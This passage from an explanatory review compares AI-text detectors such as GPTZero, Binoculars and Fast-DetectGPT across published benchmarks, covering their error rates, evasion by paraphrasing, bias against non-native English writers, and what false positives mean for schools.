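| Scientific abstracts | 0.999, 99.2% | 0.40, 0% | 0.53, 4.4% |
| Creative writing | 0.999, 97.4% | 0.82, 22.4% | 0.74, 21.6% |
| Essays | 0.999, 99.7% | 0.84, 41.9% | 0.73, 33.0% |
| Reviews of academic papers | 0.999, 99.7% | 0.49, 1.8% | 0.42, 2.7% |
| Product reviews | 0.999, 98.3% | 0.55, 1.2% | 0.42, 0.1% |

The zero-shot methods did best on essays but still missed most of the machine-written ones. On abstracts, Binoculars did worse than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.40, meaning it rated the human abstract as more machine-like than the machine-written one in 60% of comparisons. Reversing its verdicts would help slightly on abstracts but ruin the results on essays, where it usually rates the machine-written text as more machine-like.

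Adam and colleagues blame the age of the scoring models, which may no longer resemble current closed models closely enough to stand in for them. This explanation is plausible and fits Binoculars' trouble with GPT-4 in March 2024, but Adam and colleagues didn't test it, which would have required running the same formulas on newer open models.

The comparison included two older trained classifiers: HC3, trained on early ChatGPT answers, and Radar, trained in competition with a paraphrasing model. Both did worse overall than the zero-shot methods, with recall between 0% and about 6%. The other commercial classifiers, Pangram and Originality, had recall between 83% and 99.8%. The successful detectors in this test differed from the others in having recent training data.

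The paper also includes results without a zero-shot comparison. A multilingual version of GPTZero had a recall of 97.6% on 1,100 human and 1,100 machine texts in 24 languages. Of 4,631 human texts that a language model had polished, GPTZero labelled 90% as polished and about 4% as human.

Three of the four papers tested detectors on reworded machine-generated text. Nearly all the detectors did worse on this text, and each of the three papers reported that its own detector was the most accurate on it.

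### How much the test designs matter

Adam and colleagues ran Binoculars with Llama-2 7B and its chat version instead of the default pair of Falcon models, and they don't say which models they used for Fast-DetectGPT. This is a flaw in a comparison that attributes the gap to the scoring models, but it probably doesn't explain the gap's size. When Hans and colleagues tried various Llama pairs, including one with a larger chat model, the AUROC stayed above 0.99 on their test sets. Recall at the strictest threshold varied far more and fell to 0.3% in one case, so the choice of pair can greatly affect that measure.

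The thresholds also differed. Adam and colleagues set the open methods' thresholds to give a 1% false positive rate, while GPTZero and the other commercial detectors were run at their default thresholds. The recall figures therefore weren't all measured at the same false positive rate. This didn't help GPTZero against the open methods, because its accuracy and recall imply a false positive rate between 0% and 0.4%, below the open methods' 1%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, shows the same gap.

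The appendix describes different data from the main text. It lists 500 abstracts with machine versions by Mistral models, 200 essays, and 300 pieces of creative writing taken from the Fast-DetectGPT project, with machine texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. None of the four models named in the main text appears in the appendix. The appendix links to a data repository labelled as a 2025 conference submission, so it may be left over from an earlier draft.

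*GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, a later company page by Adam and Cui, describes sets of 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts from the same four models. Originality's results there on essays, creative writing and product reviews are almost identical to those in the paper, which suggests that the texts are the same and that the description in the paper's main text is the correct one.

The human texts in this test come from GPTZero's own database, though Adam and Cui say they took steps to exclude any used in training. The company also wrote the prompts for the machine versions. The test may therefore closely resemble the training data even if no text appears in both, so GPTZero might not reach the same 99% recall on other people's texts. This concern applies much less to the failure of the zero-shot methods, which had no training set for the test to resemble.

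The minimum length is only 250 characters (about 50 words). Zero-shot scores are noisy on such short texts, which could partly explain the poor results on product reviews. But noise alone shouldn't produce an AUROC of 0.42, because it moves the AUROC towards 0.5.

Adam and Cui report that GPTZero version 4.3b has an average recall of 99.6% and a false positive rate of 0.08% across four domains. They compare it only with commercial products, not with open research methods. The essays, creative writing and product reviews are available only to researchers on request, so most readers can't check the results on them.

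Adam and Cui complain, with some justification, that academic papers test GPTZero without naming the version. The company released 15 models in 2025, so a result for one is weak evidence of how the next will perform. *Fast-DetectGPT* doesn't name the version it tested, while Hans and colleagues at least give the month. But open methods can also become outdated if people keep running them with the models from their original release, as GPTZero's own comparison does with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

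The choice of source models probably mattered more than any of these details. The 2026 test used only recent commercial models, the kind for which GPTZero regularly retrains its classifier. The DetectGPT paper's main test included GPT-2 and OPT, which Adam and colleagues give as examples of weaker models on which GPTZero may generalise poorly. None of the four papers tests GPTZero on GPT-2 or OPT. The nearest evidence is from 2023, when a version of GPTZero that has long since been replaced performed at chance level on GPT-3 text. This result suggests that the weakness is real and can extend to a model much larger than GPT-2. It matters little for schools, because few students would now hand in GPT-3 text, but it could matter to someone searching old web pages for machine writing.

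## Tests by outsiders and errors in real use

### Old and new source models

GPTZero's weakness on older models is clear in the largest independent test. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) ran twelve detectors on text from eleven language models in eight domains, including news, recipes and poems. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of its roughly 15,000 human texts, then measured recall. The table shows recall on unaltered text from some of the models. A base model only continues text, while a chat model has had further training in conversation.

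| Source model | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.1% | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| ChatGPT | 99.4% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 98.5% | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 95.6% | 81.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-3 | 70.1% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-2 | 38.8% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 28.9% | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| MPT 30B, base | 24.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% |
| All eleven models | 66.5% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

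Binoculars has the best average, but the average depends on which models Dugan and colleagues chose. The top rows matter most to a teacher, and GPTZero did at least as well there. Dugan and colleagues think results like GPTZero's can be used to work out which models' text a closed detector was trained on. They generated the machine texts in November 2023, so the version of GPTZero they tested had probably already stopped using perplexity.

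The zero-shot methods also did poorly on text from base models. Both did worst on text from the MPT base model, the only source model whose output was less predictable than human writing. Its text had an average perplexity of 14.0 when measured with Llama 7B, compared with 9.1 for human text.

Generation settings could affect detection even more than the choice of model. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both detected 100% of GPT-4 news articles generated by always taking the most likely token. With random sampling and a penalty on repeated words, Binoculars detected 0.1% of Mistral's news articles and Fast-DetectGPT detected none of MPT's.

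*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes a smaller test with newer models. The team took 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. They used the developers' recommended thresholds where possible, but for Fast-DetectGPT they set a threshold that flagged 5% of 40 other human articles. GPTZero and Pangram, a rival commercial detector, gave the team free credits.

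| Texts | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars, standard threshold | Binoculars, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (caught, of 30) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (of 30) | 29 | 29 | 28 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased (of 30) | 30 | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| o1-pro (of 30) | 23 | 26 | 22 | 3 |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection (of 30) | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Human articles wrongly flagged (of 150) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

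Overall recall was 84% for GPTZero, 73% for Fast-DetectGPT and 67% for Binoculars at its standard threshold. These figures are calculated from the paper's batch results, because the overall figures printed in the paper for GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT are too high to match them.

OpenAI released o1-pro while the study was under way, and GPTZero's recall on it was only 77%. Fast-DetectGPT, with a scoring model from 2021, caught three more of the 30 articles. That difference could easily be chance, but GPTZero's low recall shows that a trained classifier can have trouble with a newly released model.

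Five freelancers who often used language models for writing were the best detectors in the study. Each judged all 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong once. Pangram was nearly as accurate. Four people who seldom or never used language models for writing did little better than guessing, though they were confident in their answers.

### How much GPTZero has changed

In a 2023 test, GPTZero correctly identified 98.1% of human-written abstracts but only 24.3% of those written by ChatGPT.

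The most recent independent figures for wholly machine-written text are far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of Chicago Booth collected 1,992 human passages. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news, blogs, résumés and reviews. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero caught between 97.1% (Claude Opus 4) and 99.7% (GPT-4.1) of each model's passages and wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human ones. The study tested three commercial detectors and an old open classifier, but not DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars.

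Jabarian and Imas also examined what happens when a school or company sets a limit on false positives and adjusts the threshold to meet it. GPTZero's recall stayed above 97% with a limit of 1%, but fell to zero with a limit of 0.5%. Its scores were nearly all at the extremes, and about 14 human passages scored as high as the machine texts. Any threshold high enough to classify those passages as human also classified the machine texts as human.

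GPTZero objected that the researchers had used the wrong score from its API, the average of the sentence probabilities. The company says that only the document probabilities are suitable for judging a whole text. It reran the test using its own document verdicts and reported one false positive in 1,992 human texts and a recall of 99.3%. In this rerun, GPTZero also outperformed Pangram, which had done best in the original study.

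The objection seems fair, but the rerun used a newer model as well as the document verdict. The model dates from December 2025, several months after the one in the study, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change. The company says it hasn't explicitly trained on these texts, though it does train on collections of the same kinds. The 99.3% is a company figure, so it doesn't replace the independent one.

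### Rewording and evasion

Different detectors fail on different kinds of altered text. Dugan and colleagues tested eleven simple alterations on RAID, none of which required any knowledge of the detector. One replaced ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin one. The text looks the same to a reader, but the scoring model receives different and very unlikely tokens. Binoculars' recall dropped from 79.6% to 37.7%, while GPTZero's barely changed. Replacing words with synonyms lowered recall to 43.5% for Binoculars and 61.0% for GPTZero.

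The evidence on whether paraphrasing helps text evade Binoculars is mixed. In RAID, a paraphrasing program left Binoculars' recall almost unchanged at 80.3%. In the test by Russell and colleagues, paraphrasing reduced the number of articles it detected from 30 out of 30 to 18. The two teams used different source models and thresholds, so the results don't directly contradict each other. RAID's paraphraser was also a version of T5, and its rewrites may themselves have looked machine-written.

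Russell and colleagues asked the five expert readers in their test which clues they looked for and compiled the answers into a guidebook. For the last batch of machine articles, they told o1-pro to write text that would avoid detection by someone using the guidebook. All the detectors except Pangram missed at least half of these articles, but the experts' majority verdict was still right every time.

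In 2025, Jabarian and Imas disguised machine-written texts with StealthGPT, a commercial tool made for this purpose. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and source model, while Pangram missed at most 5%. GPTZero's February 2026 paper describes training on the output of such tools, which may have improved its detection since then. The company's rerun of the Booth test left out the disguised texts, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

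In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and other detectors, but not GPTZero, on unfamiliar subjects and source models. They found that even moderate effort in writing the prompt could greatly reduce detection.

### Texts that people and machines write together

GPTZero points out that RAID contains only texts that are entirely human or entirely machine-written. That gap matters because many people now use a chatbot for part of a text.

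For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write short essays and scientific texts in an editor that recorded every change, often with help from models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. This produced 362 usable texts, 95 of them written without any AI help. In the main test of whole documents, a text counted as "AI" if a model had written at least half of its tokens and as "human" otherwise.

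By this rule, GPTZero had a false positive rate of 11.5%, and its F1 of 0.908 implies a recall of about 90%. By the paper's figures, about 148 texts counted as human, and GPTZero flagged about 17 of them. Roughly 50 of the 148 were partly machine-written. The researchers counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdict as "AI", so if a machine wrote 30% of a text and GPTZero labelled it mixed, they counted that as a false positive. The 11.5% is therefore not the rate at which GPTZero flags texts written entirely by people.

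Fast-DetectGPT flagged 96% of the texts that counted as human, and Binoculars flagged all of them. A detector that called every text "AI" would have had the same F1 as Binoculars. The threshold was part of the problem. Binoculars' AUROC was 0.63, so its scores still separated human from AI text a little better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, while plain likelihood reached 0.82.

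However, Dycke and colleagues ran Binoculars with Gemma-3-1B, a much smaller and newer model than the Falcon pair in the published version. Fast-DetectGPT did use one of its original scoring models, so its failure is better evidence that the published method has aged or can't handle mixed text, though the test can't show which.

None of these independent studies includes DetectGPT, because Fast-DetectGPT has largely taken its place in comparisons.

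### Writers whose first language isn't English

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors misclassified 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged 19.8% of them, and at least one flagged 97.8%. On essays by American eighth-graders, the average false positive rate was about 5%.

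Liang's team blamed the false positives on low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and constructions, which makes their text easier to predict. To test this, the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the detectors' average false positive rate on them fell to 11.6%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 56.9%.

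The 61.3% is an average over seven products, not GPTZero's own rate. The tests date from early 2023, when GPTZero still relied on perplexity. DetectGPT was not among the seven, and Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars didn't exist yet.

Hans and colleagues responded to this criticism by testing Binoculars on different essays, which learners had posted on a website for improving their English. Binoculars was 99.67% accurate on both the original essays and grammar-corrected versions. Since all the texts were human-written, this means a false positive rate of 0.33%, or about one essay in 300.

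The low rate is good evidence in Binoculars' favour. The comparison between the two sets is weaker evidence, because correcting grammar leaves most of a writer's vocabulary unchanged, whereas Liang's team had changed the vocabulary. It shows that grammatical mistakes have little effect on the verdict, but not how Binoculars would do on the TOEFL essays.

GPTZero says the finding is out of date, which is plausible because the company has replaced the method that Liang's team tested. But the 91 essays have been public since 2023, and a company that keeps training on new data could correct its results on those essays without fixing the wider problem. For a retest to be convincing, someone outside the company would need to run it on new essays.

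The newer independent tests don't provide a separate measurement for non-native English writers. Dugan and colleagues write that their results support Liang's finding, but their benchmark, RAID, has no collection of learner writing. The articles in Russell and colleagues' test came from professional publications. Dycke and colleagues required only intermediate English, so their writers probably included many non-native speakers, but their main results don't separate these from the rest.

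### What the error rates mean for 1,000 essays

If a school checks 1,000 essays and a chatbot wrote 100 of them, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. One flag in 11 is therefore a mistake. With a false positive rate of 0.01% and the same share of chatbot essays, the detector would wrongly flag about one student for every 11,000 essays checked.

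The share of mistaken flags depends heavily on how many students cheat. If a chatbot wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the first detector would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than half of its flags would be mistaken.

At the 0.71% false positive rate found in the Booth study, GPTZero would wrongly flag about 6 of the 900 students. At the company's own figure of 0.05%, it would wrongly flag about one student in every two batches of 900. Neither figure comes from student essays.

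Some groups of students can also be wrongly flagged more often than the average. If 100 of the 900 honest students were writing in a second language, a detector with the same error rate as the 2023 detectors had on the TOEFL essays would wrongly flag about 61 of them.

A tester would need about 30,000 human texts with no false positives to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is as low as 0.01%. The Booth study had 1,992 human texts, and Russell and colleagues had 150. GPTZero had one false positive in those 150, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

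### Testing a product that keeps changing

The Booth paper identifies the version of GPTZero it tested only as "API v2", which is the name of the programming interface, not the model behind it. According to GPTZero, the website and the interface always use the latest model. Someone who repeats the Booth test today therefore gets a different detector, and if the result changes, they can't check the old one.

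Dycke and colleagues compared the open detectors on five more datasets but left out GPTZero and Pangram because running both on everything would have cost over $1,500.

Outsiders can still run several detectors on the same texts in the same week, which gives a fair ranking for that week. They can also find kinds of text where a product fails, as Dugan's team did with text from base models. To follow a product over time, they would need to keep a set of texts private and resubmit it at intervals.

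Public texts are less suitable for this, because developers can train on them. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a competition on RAID, several teams reached a recall of over 99% at a 5% false positive rate when they could train on all of its domains and source models. Dugan and colleagues had expected something like this, so they withheld the labels for a tenth of the data and gave detectors trained on RAID a separate leaderboard. The separate leaderboard relies on developers reporting honestly what they trained on.

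Outside researchers can run and modify Binoculars because its method is published. In September 2026, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari did both in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, using the original Falcon models. When someone inserts human passages into machine text, a few very surprising tokens can outweigh the evidence from all the others, so they capped how much any one token could add to the measured surprise. With a fifth of the text replaced at random, the cap raised Binoculars' recall by 27 percentage points at a target false positive rate of 5%. Only the company behind GPTZero could test a similar change to its detector.

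Replacing the ageing Falcon models in Binoculars with newer ones requires a new threshold, and the published error rates then no longer apply.
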